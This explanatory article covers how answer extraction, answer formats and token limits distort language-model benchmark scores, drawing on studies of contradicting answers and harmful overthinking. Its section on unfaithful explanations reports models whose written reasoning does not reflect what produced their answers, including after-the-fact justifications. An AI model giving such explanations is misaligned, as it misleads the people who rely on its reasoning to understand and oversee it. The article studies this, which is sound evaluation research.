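# Right reasoning, wrong verdict: how answer formats and answer extraction distort AI evaluations

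## How a model's answer becomes a score

An evaluation, or benchmark, is a set of tasks used to measure what a language model can do. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce more of it. Many evaluations consist of questions with known answers. Software compares each response with an answer key, and the score is the share of responses that match. Usually nobody reads the individual responses, so marking mistakes can go unnoticed. In *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, nine countries and the European Union advise evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgment on a representative sample. They also advise reading transcripts, since formatting errors may not show up in the totals.

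A response can contain the correct result and still score zero. Sometimes the model works out the right number but gives a different one as its answer, and an evaluation that grades final answers is right to mark this wrong. In other cases the model answers correctly but the grading software misreads the answer, so the zero carries no information about the model. These errors look the same in a table of scores, so distinguishing them requires tracing the response through each step from question to score.

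### How a model writes an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short word, a piece of a longer one, a few digits or a punctuation mark. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far. A program then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the pick. Evaluators set it to zero when they want the program to always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, gives default temperatures in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of zero for ordinary models and 0.6 for reasoning models, which write a long derivation before they reply. Even at temperature zero, which should make responses repeatable, some variation remains, according to the International Network for Advanced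 AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, for instance because providers process requests in batches.

The model produces both the derivation and the answer through this process. When a response ends with "the answer is 30", the 30 is a continuation that the preceding text made likely, not the output of a separate calculator. A correct derivation makes the correct number very likely but does not guarantee it.

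Chain-of-thought prompting also relies on each new token depending on the text before it. The evaluator has the model write out its steps before answering, and these steps help the model reach results it would miss if it answered immediately.

### One question from derivation to mark

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple question: what is the perimeter of a right triangle whose legs measure 5 and 12 cm? The answer is 30 cm.

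The *derivation* is the written reasoning, for example that a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm has a hypotenuse of √(25 + 144) = 13 cm and so a perimeter of 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm. Evaluators cap the number of tokens a model may write, and a response that hits the cap before its last line has no final answer, even if its reasoning is correct. This is called *truncation*. Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) encountered it in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* while testing whether models can apply logical rules under made-up names. With a cap of 256 tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 44% of the five-step problems for one renamed rule, against 98% for the same rule under its usual name. With a cap of 2,048 tokens, it solved 100% of the problems for the renamed rule. Its score had been low under the smaller cap because the made-up name led to longer responses, not because it confused the model.

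Next the model states a result as final, its *declared answer*. If the derivation arrives at 30 and the last line reads "Answer: 32", the response has a *contradicting answer*. In all 31 errors that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 made on the seven-step problems of Rao and colleagues, the last step came to True but the declared answer was False. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports a related pattern in an older model, which sometimes reached the right result, then continued with unnecessary steps and ended with a wrong result.

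The *answer format* is the form in which the evaluator wants the answer, such as a letter, a yes or no, or a number in a box. Suppose the triangle question has four options, option C is 30 cm, and the model finishes with "The perimeter is 30 cm" but gives no letter. Software that searches for a letter finds none and records a zero. That zero is fair if the test is meant to measure instruction-following, but not if it is meant to measure geometry.

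A format can also distort the answer itself, especially in a *forced choice*, which permits only the listed options and no qualification. In their experiments, Kojima and colleagues asked a model where a well-used toy car is likely to be, and the options included "child's room" and "house". The model reasoned that the car would be in a child's room and that a child's room is in a house, so it chose "house". The answer key had "child's room", but Kojima and colleagues labelled the reasoning correct.

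*Extraction* picks one answer out of everything the model wrote. A simple rule is to take the first number. If the answer line reads "5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm", that rule returns 5 instead of 30.

The *equivalence check* then tests whether the extracted answer means the same as the key. If the extracted answer is "30 cm" and the key is "30", a character-by-character comparison finds a mismatch, and the response scores zero because it included the unit.

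The last step is to record the mark, which can be wrong even after a sound comparison if the answer key is wrong. If someone mistakenly types 32 into the key, every correct response to that question scores zero. Even well-known benchmarks have keys that need correcting. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) ran part of their study on a version of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, in which experts had reviewed and corrected problematic questions. Technical failures can also lower scores. Artificial Analysis repeats a failed request up to 30 times and reviews by hand whatever still fails, but acknowledges that a model's score may be lower, though not materially, if all of its providers block certain questions.

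### Where extraction came from

Extraction as a separate step goes back to 2022 experiments by Kojima and colleagues. Earlier chain-of-thought prompts included a few solved examples that each ended in a set form, such as "The answer is" followed by the answer, and the model copied that form. Kojima and colleagues got the model to reason without examples by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, which raised an OpenAI model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 10.4% to 40.7%. But with no example to copy, the model could end its reasoning in any form, so they used a second prompt to extract the answer.

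The first prompt contains the question and the step-by-step sentence, and the model writes a derivation. The second prompt repeats all of that, including the derivation, and adds an unfinished phrase for the model to complete. For arithmetic the phrase is "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and for multiple choice it is "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is". The completion may still be wordy, so a short program keeps only the first number, the first capital letter, or the first yes or no, a step Kojima and colleagues call "answer cleansing". For example, the program reduces "Probably 375 and 376" to 375.

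An answer can therefore change twice after the derivation ends. The model may write a final answer that differs from the one it derived, and the program may then extract an answer other than the one the model wrote.

The wording of the phrase alone could change a score by more than 40 points. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the same model without step-by-step reasoning scored 12.7% after "The answer (Yes or No) is" and 54.3% after "The answer is". Guessing gets about half of such questions right, so 12.7% can hardly reflect what the model knew. Most likely, the program could not find a yes or no in many of the completions. With step-by-step reasoning, the scores were close, at 54.8% and 52.3% respectively.

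The method spread quickly. *Large Language Models are Pretty Good Zero-Shot Video Game Bug Detectors* (2022) adopted the second prompt to have the model extract its own answer "instead of performing text processing". Current tools also keep the stages apart. NVIDIA's *Scoring* documentation for a set of evaluation tools lists pattern extraction and text comparison as separate modules. Artificial Analysis uses text patterns to extract the letter in multiple-choice tests. For 1,000 difficult open questions, it uses a language model to check whether the answer matches the key. Several of its newer evaluations require a working program and run it against tests, so there is no answer to extract.

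### Notation and the two kinds of marking error

Molfese and colleagues write the process down compactly. A model $f$ receives a question $q$ with a set of choices $C$ and produces a response $t$. An extraction method $s$ turns the response into an extracted answer $s(t)$:

$$t = f(q, C), \qquad \hat{c} = s(t)$$

If $a_i$ is the key's answer to question $i$ and there are $N$ questions, accuracy is the share of extracted answers that match the key:

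$$\mathrm{Acc}(f, s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[s(t_i) = a_i\right]$$

$\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is not. If a question has no listed options, $C$ is empty and the equals sign stands for the whole equivalence check.

Accuracy here depends on $s$ as well as $f$, so changing the extraction method can change the score even if the model and its responses stay the same.

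*First-token scoring* does not use a written response. It ends the prompt with "Answer:" and selects the option label with the highest next-token probability, that is, the $c$ in $C$ with the largest $P(c \mid q, C, \text{"Answer:"})$. This requires little compute, but it cannot handle a response in which the model reasons before choosing.

A *false negative* is a correct declared answer that the grader marks wrong. A *false positive* is a wrong declared answer that the grader marks right, as when the model derives the correct answer, 30, but declares 32, and the software extracts the 30. Both terms depend only on the declared answer and its mark, so if the software extracts the 32 and the model scores zero, that is not a false negative, even if the derivation is sound.

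Some responses are hard to classify. When Kojima and colleagues asked a model what is necessary for getting in shape, it answered "B, C, and D". The correct answer was B, so a rule that takes the first capital letter marks the response correct. This is a false positive if naming three letters doesn't count as answering a question that asks for one.

The recorded accuracy equals the true share of correct declared answers, minus the false negatives, plus the false positives, each as a share of all questions. Suppose a model declares 80 correct answers out of 100, and the grading produces six false negatives and four false positives. The recorded accuracy is then 78%, which is only two points too low, but ten of the 100 marks are wrong. All ten errors would affect a study of which questions are hard for the model.

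### Right and wrong reasoning, right and wrong answers

Reasoning and answer can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. Liu, Sanyal and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection*, sorted responses this way for three models that are now old, using short puzzles about whom a pronoun refers to. In one, a guard is a fan of a writer "because he was the best at writing romantic novels". The model noted that the guard admired the writer's novels, and then answered that "he" was the guard. With the triangle, the combinations look like this:

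| | Declared answer right | Declared answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning right** | Finds 13, adds up to 30, declares 30 | Finds 13, adds up to 30, declares 32 |
| **Reasoning wrong** | Writes 16 for the hypotenuse, then adds 13 without comment, declares 30 | Writes 16, adds up to 33, declares 33 |

A final-answer score distinguishes the columns of this table but not its rows. Barez and colleagues call the bottom-left case silent error correction and report that it occurs often in multi-step maths problems.

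The top-right cell and the set of contradicting answers only partly overlap. Liu and colleagues count reasoning as right if no step in it is false, even if it stops short of a result, so in some of their cases there is no result for the answer to contradict. Contradicting answers can also appear in the bottom row. For example, a model that writes 16, adds up to 33 and then answers 30 has contradicted itself but is marked correct.

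### Contradicting answers and unfaithful explanations

Researchers also study unfaithful explanations, in which the written reasoning is not what produced the answer. Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the result. They break this down into four requirements: causal relevance (the steps make a difference to the conclusion), causal dependence (the conclusion depends on the steps), completeness (the explanation leaves out nothing critical), and soundness (the reasoning meets normal standards such as logical correctness). They relax the soundness requirement somewhat, since a model can faithfully report bad reasoning.

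Their triangle example applies here too. If someone adds the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the prompt, a model may copy the 32 into its final step and give 32 as its answer without mentioning the hint. The derivation and the answer then agree, but the written steps don't show where the answer came from.

Models can also give unfaithful reasoning when no hint has been planted. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models opposite questions separately, for example whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200 and to the second 126 times out of 200. In one pair of responses, it justified the first no by citing hemispheres and the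 second by arguing that "south of" means little between continents. Each response looks coherent alone, so the problem is visible only when the two are compared. Across 4,834 such pairs, the rate of unfaithfulness ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, both well behind today's models.

Contradiction and unfaithfulness call for different checks. A careful reader can find a contradiction between two pieces of text in a single transcript. A claim of unfaithfulness is about what caused the answer, so testing it takes an experiment, such as altering a step or the prompt and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes the same distinction between consistency and causal dependence, and notes that a consistent chain may still be a justification after the fact.

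Researchers do not agree, though, on whether such contradictions count as unfaithfulness. Rao and colleagues describe theirs as the converse, with reasoning that is faithful and correct and only the answer wrong. To check that the reasoning contained the right answer, they showed Claude's 31 chains to the same model in new conversations and asked what value the last step had computed. It gave the correct value all 31 times, and GPT-4o did so 30 times. The reasoning may still be unfaithful, because an answer that departs from its derivation seems to fail the test of causal dependence. Arcuschin and colleagues list steps that contradict the final answer among the usual signs of unfaithfulness. The declared answer was wrong under either description, so the mark is the same.

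## When a correct derivation ends in a contradicting answer

Contradicting answers are hard to count because someone has to check the derivation as well as the answer. Derivations in logic puzzles are easier to check, since a program can verify every step. The Novel Operator Test, a benchmark that Rao and colleagues built from such puzzles, has produced some of the clearest cases.

### The Novel Operator Test

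An operator here is a rule that takes two values, each True or False, and returns one value. AND, for instance, returns True only if both inputs are True. Two inputs allow four combinations, so a four-row truth table defines an operator completely.

Rao and colleagues used nine operators. AND, OR, XOR (True when the inputs differ) and IF-THEN have familiar names. BLIF, TARN, QUEX and DREM are known rules under invented names. DREM, for example, returns True when the inputs match. The ninth, ZENT, has the same truth table as XOR, so comparing the two shows whether an unfamiliar name alone makes a problem harder.

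Each problem gives the model the truth table and the values of some variables. The model must then work out the value of a chain, in which the result of each step becomes the first input of the next. The chains are one to ten steps long, with 50 problems for each operator at each length. The five models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.1 70B, o3-mini and QwQ-32B, all much less capable than today's models. QwQ-32B was not run on some of the longer chains because of the cost.

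A short invented example shows the failure. IF-THEN returns False only when the first input is True and the second is False. Take the chain ((A IF-THEN B) IF-THEN C) IF-THEN D, where A is True, B is False, C is False and D is True:

| Step | First input | Second input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True (A) | False (B) | False |
| 2 | False (from step 1) | False (C) | True |
| 3 | True (from step 2) | True (D) | True |

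The correct answer is True. A model with this failure writes all three lines correctly and then answers False. It gets the same score as a model that misread the table.

When a question has only two possible answers, a final answer that contradicts the derivation always reverses the mark. A correct derivation is marked wrong, but an incorrect one is marked right, so reviewing only the responses marked wrong will miss some contradictions.

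Claude Sonnet 4's only errors in 450 problems were its 31 contradicting answers on the seven-step chains. In each, its steps correctly came to True, but it then declared the answer False. Ten involved ZENT, eight IF-THEN, eight DREM and five TARN. Repeating one operator seven times might have caused these errors, so Rao and colleagues also tried mixed-operator chains of three, five or seven steps. Claude made 19 errors on these, and 17 had the same pattern.

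Claude could read the correct value off its own chains in new conversations, and a stricter prompt prevented the errors. The stricter prompt required Claude to write down the inputs, the matching row of the truth table and the result for each step, and then fill in a line for the final answer. On a fresh set of 300 seven-step problems, Claude made 34 errors with the ordinary prompt, all of the same kind, and none with the stricter prompt.

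### Other explanations for the 31 errors

Rao and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is sound and that the model fails when it generates its answer. They call this failure structural rather than random, and their reruns partly support that claim. In 900 runs at temperature zero, Claude produced 57 contradicting answers (6.3%), close to the original 6.9%. Higher temperatures gave similar rates.

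Only 46% of the original 31 problems failed again at temperature zero. If the 900 runs were two passes over the 450 problems, those 31 account for about half of the 57 failures, and the rest were on problems Claude had solved the first time. Some problems are much more prone to the failure than others, but a single rerun would have missed about half of the original cases.

It is also unclear how far the failure extends beyond Claude. GPT-4o and o3-mini made no errors on seven-step chains. Judging by their accuracy, Llama made 36 errors and QwQ-32B made 35, both more than Claude, but Rao and colleagues report checking the steps only for Claude's errors. Llama and QwQ-32B may have contradicted correct derivations in some cases, or they may have applied the rules wrongly.

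Chain length is also an odd explanation, because Claude's errors rose from 14 at six steps to 31 at seven, then fell to five at eight. Rao and colleagues suggest that at seven steps the derivation becomes too long for the model to extract the answer reliably, and that at eight the model may become more cautious, but they do not test this hypothesis. It also doesn't explain why Claude solved all 50 seven-step XOR chains but only 40 of the 50 ZENT chains, even though both follow the same truth table. The gap was nearly as large in the second set of problems, with 50 and 41 correct. Rao and colleagues found no significant effect of the name at five steps, but the name does seem to matter at seven.

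The prompt may have contributed. The standard version told the model to "Answer with only True or False", but Claude wrote about 350 tokens anyway. A model given that instruction might answer first and derive second. The wrong answer would then be a guess, and a correct derivation after it would show little about whether the model can report the result it derived. Rao and colleagues describe the opposite order, in which the model computes True at the last step of each chain and then answers False. Their description is the main evidence about the order, because a count of computed and declared values would be the same either way.

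The grading program may also have misread some answers. Responses to these problems contain the words True and False many times, and the program has to pick the right one. The new conversations don't rule this out, because Rao and colleagues asked for the value of the last step, not the declared answer. Nothing in the results suggests misreading, but anyone repeating the experiment should check the last lines of the failed responses.

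The template leaves the same questions open. It spelled out the steps, dropped the instruction to give only True or False, and ended with a fixed line for the answer. Any of these changes could have removed the errors. Rao and colleagues also tested a simpler prompt that asked for the reasoning and then a clearly marked final answer, but only with GPT-4o on shorter chains, where the model erred because it answered with hardly any derivation.

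### Earlier measurements

Liu and colleagues (2023) counted three types of self-contradiction: correct reasoning with a wrong answer, wrong reasoning with a correct answer, and reasoning that contradicts itself. For the sentence "The cleaner got mad at the farmer because she brought lots of dirt", for instance, a model wrote that the farmer brought the dirt and then concluded that "she" was the cleaner.

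On 50 questions from WinoBias, a set of pronoun puzzles that tests for gender stereotypes about jobs, the rate without worked examples in the prompt was 28% for GPT-3.5, 48% for Mistral 7B and 10% for Claude 3 Opus. These figures combine all three types, and wrong reasoning with a correct answer made up a large part of them.

Liu and colleagues then labelled 2,126 responses from GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B by hand. Correct reasoning usually led to a correct answer. For GPT-3.5, correct reasoning with a wrong answer made up about 25% of the 129 contradictions on sentences that go against a stereotype, and about 5% of the 196 on sentences that fit one. Each group had 353 sentences, so these cases were roughly 9% and 3% of GPT-3.5's responses in the two groups.

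Even these figures overstate the number of contradicting answers, because most of the cases had incomplete reasoning. In one puzzle, a carpenter had to hire an assistant "because he was a friend of a friend". The model restated the sentence, added that the carpenter had done the hiring, and answered that "he" was the carpenter. None of the steps were false, but none of them established who "he" was.

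Liu and colleagues also found that in such cases the models usually settled on an answer before completing the reasoning. However, the labelled responses came from a prompt that asked for the answer before the reasoning, so the finding may reflect the prompt as much as the models. In the team's smaller experiments, prompts that asked for the reasoning first gave a similar pattern of contradiction rates.

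In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' reasoning supports their answers in six languages. They collected about 65,000 responses from six models to multiple-choice questions, mostly on history and government. They translated the non-English responses into English and removed the final answers. An AI judge then read the remaining text and chose the option that the reasoning supported, or marked the reasoning as inconclusive. A response counted as inconsistent if the judge's choice differed from the model's answer.

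The inconsistency rate ranged from 0.9% to 3.1% in English and from 8.5% to 13.3% in Korean. Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, the only model that writes a long derivation first, had the lowest rate in every language but Ukrainian. Inconsistency was more common among wrong answers, at 3% to 13% in English and 18% to 28% in Korean. Combining these figures with the models' accuracy shows that wrong answers with reasoning that did not support them made up 0.4% to 6.7% of all responses, depending on the model and language. Correct reasoning with a wrong answer must be rarer still, since the reasoning could also have pointed to another wrong option or to none.

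The judge was not very accurate either. It matched two human annotators on only 15 of the 24 responses where they agreed with each other. In one example that Ovalle and colleagues print, the judge seems to have made a mistake. The reasoning, translated from Ukrainian, rejects option A because Africa does not have the lowest economic growth, and endorses option D, but the judge chose A. Translation could also have broken some links between reasoning and answer. Ovalle and colleagues had a native speaker check 30 responses in Spanish, but Spanish had some of the lowest rates, so that check is weak evidence about Korean. The difference between languages may well be real, but the percentages are rough.

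### Reasoning models in 2026

Newer models still give answers that don't follow from their reasoning. In *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, Santano (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and gpt-oss-120b on several safety evaluations. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, read each transcript and decided whether the answer followed from the reasoning. It did not check whether the answer was correct.

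The share of inconsistent responses ranged from 0% to 26%. On open-ended moral questions, it was about 1% for Gemini and DeepSeek and 10% for gpt-oss-120b. It was often higher on multiple-choice questions about the model's own situation. Gemini had the highest share, 26%, on questions about which stage of its development a text belonged to.

Only a small number of these cases were reversals, where the reasoning reached one conclusion and the model declared another. The two most common labels were for reasoning too thin to have produced the answer and for reasoning that did not engage with the question. One DeepSeek response with the second label consisted only of "(B) No".

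Santano shows one reversal from Gemini in full. The question was which stage of development some computer-generated build files came from. Gemini's reasoning first leaned towards pretraining, then concluded that the question's framing pointed to an evaluation, but its answer was pretraining. Google provides only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, so the full version may have returned to pretraining before the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was excluded from the study because its default settings returned no reasoning.

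The judge probably missed some reversals. Santano had tested it on 60 transcripts, many of them edited to contain a known inconsistency, and it found about three quarters of the reversals. Even so, the rate of reversals on these tasks seems far below the headline figure of 26%.

A contradicting answer can also follow a derivation that never finds the right result. *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction* (Rathva, 2026) describes one such response from a set of competition maths problems. QwQ-32B proposed 34, correctly showed that it failed, and submitted it anyway, although it had 505 tokens left. The correct answer was 797. Another model with the same token limit rejected its own candidate after a similar check. This is a single case, but it shows that a model can validly refute an answer and still submit it.

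Other mistakes at the end are more ordinary. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two examples, in which a model solves a problem correctly but copies the wrong option or rounds incorrectly in the last step. Rounding is part of the derivation, so a reader might call the rounding mistake a calculation error rather than a contradiction.

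### Right answers abandoned midway

Sometimes a model reaches the right answer and then revises it to a wrong one. In the triangle problem, it might compute a perimeter of 30 cm, then switch to treating 12 cm as the hypotenuse, recalculate the third side as √(144 − 25) ≈ 10.9 cm, and give a perimeter of 27.9 cm. This is not a contradicting answer, because 27.9 follows from the last part of the derivation. The mistake is in the reasoning, even though the correct result appears earlier in the response.

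Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, call this harmful overthinking. To measure it, they cut off a model's reasoning after each line and made the model answer immediately by adding a fixed text that begins "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem", followed by the start of a final answer.

Let $\hat{y}_i$ be the answer that the model gives after $i$ lines, $N$ the total number of lines and $y$ the correct answer. The first point at which the model can answer correctly is

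$$\tau = \min\{\, i : \hat{y}_i = y \,\}$$

with $\tau = \infty$ if it never can. A response shows harmful overthinking if $\tau$ is finite but the final answer $\hat{y}_N$ is wrong. The rate over a set of questions $D$ is

$$H = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \mathbb{1}\left[\tau < \infty \ \text{and}\ \hat{y}_N \neq y\right]$$

where $x$ is the question.

For five models that reason about images, the rate was 3.9% to 7.8% on a benchmark of science diagrams and 6.6% to 14.2% on a set of visual maths problems. On another, harder set of maths problems, stopping one model at its first correct answer would have raised its score by 23 points. This isn't possible in practice because it requires knowing the correct answer in advance. Caldarella and colleagues found the same problem in text-only models.

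These rates probably overstate how often a model abandons an answer it had worked out. The first correct answer often came before any reasoning, when the model may just have guessed. Asking again after every line also gives a model whose answer keeps changing many chances to be right once. Caldarella and colleagues reply that lucky guesses should be more common on multiple-choice questions, but the rate there was 11%, compared with 24% for free-form answers. This is a reasonable argument against pure guessing, but the two groups contain different questions, and models that often get the free-form ones wrong have more opportunities to lose a correct answer.

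Most of the 4,842 responses that lost a correct answer went wrong through faulty logic or by misreading the image, and few contained calculation errors. Stopping the reasoning early made responses shorter but did not reduce the rate of harmful overthinking.

Self-doubt may play a part. *Know When to Stop* (2026) examined 960 attempts by a small model, Nemotron-4B, at competition maths problems and counted phrases that signal doubt, a change of strategy or a contradiction. The results suggest that much of the wasted reasoning consists of cycles of self-reflection that lead the model away from earlier progress. But this is only a correlation, and a model that is already struggling with a problem is also likely to express more doubt.

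Some studies group abandoned answers with contradicting ones. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), which studied models compressed to use less memory, used GPT-5 to sort maths errors into four categories. GPT-5 had to choose "overthinking" whenever the correct answer appeared anywhere in the reasoning but was not the final answer. That rule counts a model as overthinking even if it correctly derives True and immediately answers False. Separating the two kinds of error would help someone decide how to fix them, because a clearer answer line might help with a contradicting answer but not with a derivation that has gone wrong.

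### Proposed causes

One possible explanation is that the model settles on an answer early and the derivation fails to change it. Some evidence suggests that models do settle early. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that, in five reasoning models, 41% to 52% of the reasoning came after the model could first give its eventual answer. On a history question in Goodfire's *reasoning theater*, researchers could predict the correct answer from the model's internal activity before the model had finished reading the prompt, yet it went on to write that it needed to recall the facts.

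But a history question needs no derivation. For arithmetic, Garcia (2026) found in *The Last Word Often Wins* that models fixed their answer early in fewer than 5% of cases. A seven-step logic chain is more like arithmetic, since the model can hardly know the result before doing the steps. The model could still start with a leaning towards False that the derivation does not fully overcome, which would fit the direction of Claude's errors, all of which were towards False.

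In his main experiment, Garcia gave models correct solutions to school maths problems with only the final answer line changed to a wrong answer, then asked them for the answer. Qwen 2.5-7B repeated the wrong answer in all 200 cases, and Mistral-7B in 98% of 500. The larger Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, did so in 30% of cases, and Qwen 2.5-32B in 1%. Larger models seem better at using the steps, but Garcia tested the two larger ones with a less forceful version of the wrong line, so size may not explain the whole difference.

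This could explain why a small model that states its answer first does not correct it later, but not how a wrong answer can follow a correct derivation.

*From Perception to Integration* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, comes closer to that question. It measured whether the correct answer was recoverable at several points, including the last token of the reasoning and the moment just before the final choice. Between those two points, accuracy stayed high for the Qwen models but fell for both Gemma models. So some models seem to lose the answer between finishing the reasoning and declaring a result, which is where Rao and colleagues place Claude's failure. The problem also seems to vary between model families.

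The required format and the model's training may also matter. Santano suggests that when the answer is a single letter, some models' reasoning has little influence on it. *CORA* (2026) examines mismatches between reasoning and answers in models whose training rewarded correct answers.

Any of these causes could have produced Claude's 31 errors. Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so outside researchers cannot measure its internal activity as they can with Gemma or Qwen. They could start with QwQ-32B, which is openly available and made 35 errors on the same seven-step chains.

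## Giving the model room to reason before it answers

A model can write out a full derivation and then give an answer that contradicts it. A test can also make the model answer before it has finished a derivation, because the prompt asks for the answer first or for the answer alone, or because the length limit is too low. A strict output structure can create any of these three conditions.

### Answer first or reasoning first

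A model's probability of writing a particular response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, write it as

$$\pi_\theta(z \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $x$ the prompt, $z$ a response of $T$ tokens, $z_t$ the token at position $t$ and $z_{<t}$ all the tokens before it. Later tokens do not appear in the formula for an earlier one.

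Suppose a response consists of some reasoning $r$ and an answer $a$. If the reasoning comes first, the model picks the answer according to $P(a \mid x, r)$. If the answer comes first, the model picks it according to $P(a \mid x)$, and the reasoning that follows depends on the answer but cannot affect it. A model that opens with "32 cm" for the triangle then has to contradict itself or adjust its arithmetic to match.

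For easy questions, the computation a model does before it writes its first token is enough. Reasoning models are also less exposed to the problem, since they work out the answer before the visible reply.

Asking a model for reasoning does not guarantee that the model will give it before the answer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes long production prompts in which instructions to lead with the conclusion undermined a template that put the reasoning first.

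### Bare answer or shown work

On short chains in the Novel Operator Test, GPT-4o followed the instruction to answer with only True or False. In a control experiment, Rao and colleagues gave it 30 two-step problems using the operator TARN, which returns True only when both inputs are False. Its responses averaged eight tokens, and it got 33% right. They then asked it to show its reasoning step by step and finish with a line marked "FINAL ANSWER". The responses grew to about 500 tokens, and the score rose to 100%.

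The marked line may have made the answers easier to extract, but a response of a few tokens is hard to misread, so nearly all of the gain probably came from the reasoning. A score of 33% is lower than coin tosses would get on average, so the model may have been using a wrong shortcut. The main experiment gave a similar result, 36% on 50 problems.

On three-step TARN chains, GPT-4o did not follow the instruction, wrote about 320 tokens on average and scored 98%. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that two-step chains are harder for the model than three-step chains.

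A model can answer some questions correctly without showing its work. GPT-4o got every AND and OR problem in the control experiment right with a single token. When it had to show its work on two-step AND problems, it got the same score but used an average of 361 tokens, and on five-step ones it used 770. A prompt that asks for reasoning therefore needs a much higher length limit.

### How length limits lose answers

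When GPT-4o had room to finish the five-step ZENT problems, its responses averaged 357 tokens and all were correct. Few could have finished within the 256-token limit, yet 44% were still marked correct under that limit. The grading program most likely picked up a "True" or "False" from the unfinished reasoning, which would match the answer key about half the time. Truncation can therefore produce scores that look like guessing when a question has two possible answers.

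Qian and He measured how often the final answer was missing or unreadable after different lengths of reasoning. They let three small open models reason for a set number of tokens, then added the words "Final answer:" for them to complete. In most cases almost every answer was readable. The exception was Tülu-3-8B on MathArena, a set of recent competition maths problems. The table compares it with Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, an older problem set, where missing or unreadable answers were the next most common.

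| Reasoning tokens allowed | Unreadable answers, Tülu on MathArena | Unreadable answers, Llama on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.3% |
| 64 | 0.03% | 3.3% |
| 128 | 42.7% | 3.0% |
| 256 | 59.1% | 2.0% |
| 512 | 48.7% | 1.3% |
| 1,024 | 10.7% | 1.0% |
| 2,048 | 0.5% | 0.9% |

It is unclear why Tülu's rate peaked in the middle. Perhaps the model was interrupted partway through a derivation and continued it instead of answering. The missing answers hardly affected its score because it solved under 1% of these problems in the main experiment, and its error rate was still high at 2,048 tokens.

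On GSM8K, Tülu's accuracy rose from 14% with no reasoning to 85% with 256 tokens and 88% with 2,048. Almost every answer was readable at every length, so this gain came from the reasoning itself.

The added words made a large difference for Llama. In the main experiment, which had a limit of 1,024 tokens and did not add these words at the end, 27.7% of Llama's responses to MATH problems lacked the required boxed answer, and these made up about half of its failures. With the added words and the same limit, the rate was 1.0% on a smaller set of MATH problems. Some of the responses without a box may have been complete but in the wrong format, so 27.7% is an upper bound on the truncation rate.

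In *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 30 models on GSM8K and on 500 MATH problems. They either cut a response off at the limit or interrupted it 25 tokens earlier with "Time's Up! Therefore, the final answer is:". Under tight limits, models scored higher on both benchmarks when interrupted than when cut off. But the two methods measure different things, because an interrupted model has to answer from an unfinished derivation, and some of its correct answers may be guesses.

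Tight token limits can favour giving an answer first. With 150 tokens per GSM8K problem, Qwen2.5-32B scored 56.3% when it reasoned step by step and 88.8% when it gave a quick answer and then checked it. Answering early meant it already had an answer when the limit cut it off. Without a tight limit, step-by-step reasoning reached 95.9%. A few models, including Gemma 2 9B, did slightly better with step-by-step reasoning even at 150 tokens.

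A token limit can also change which model looks better. With limits between 100 and 400 tokens, the 7B version of Qwen2.5 outscored the 14B version on GSM8K with step-by-step prompts, although the larger model was more accurate when both had room to finish. The smaller model's responses were about 14% shorter. Reasoning models need particularly high limits. A 14B model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.6% on the MATH problems with 4,096 tokens and 87.4% with 8,192.

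### Does structured output harm reasoning?

Evaluators often want answers in JSON, a text format with named fields that software can read directly, such as {"reason": "5 + 12 + 13 = 30", "answer": 30}. They can ask for JSON in the prompt or enforce it with constrained decoding, in which a program blocks any token that would break the format.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that such formats harm reasoning. When they prescribed the JSON fields for GSM8K problems, accuracy fell from 76% to 49% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 75% to 49% for Llama 3 8B and from 87% to 23% for Claude 3 Haiku. Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at 89%.

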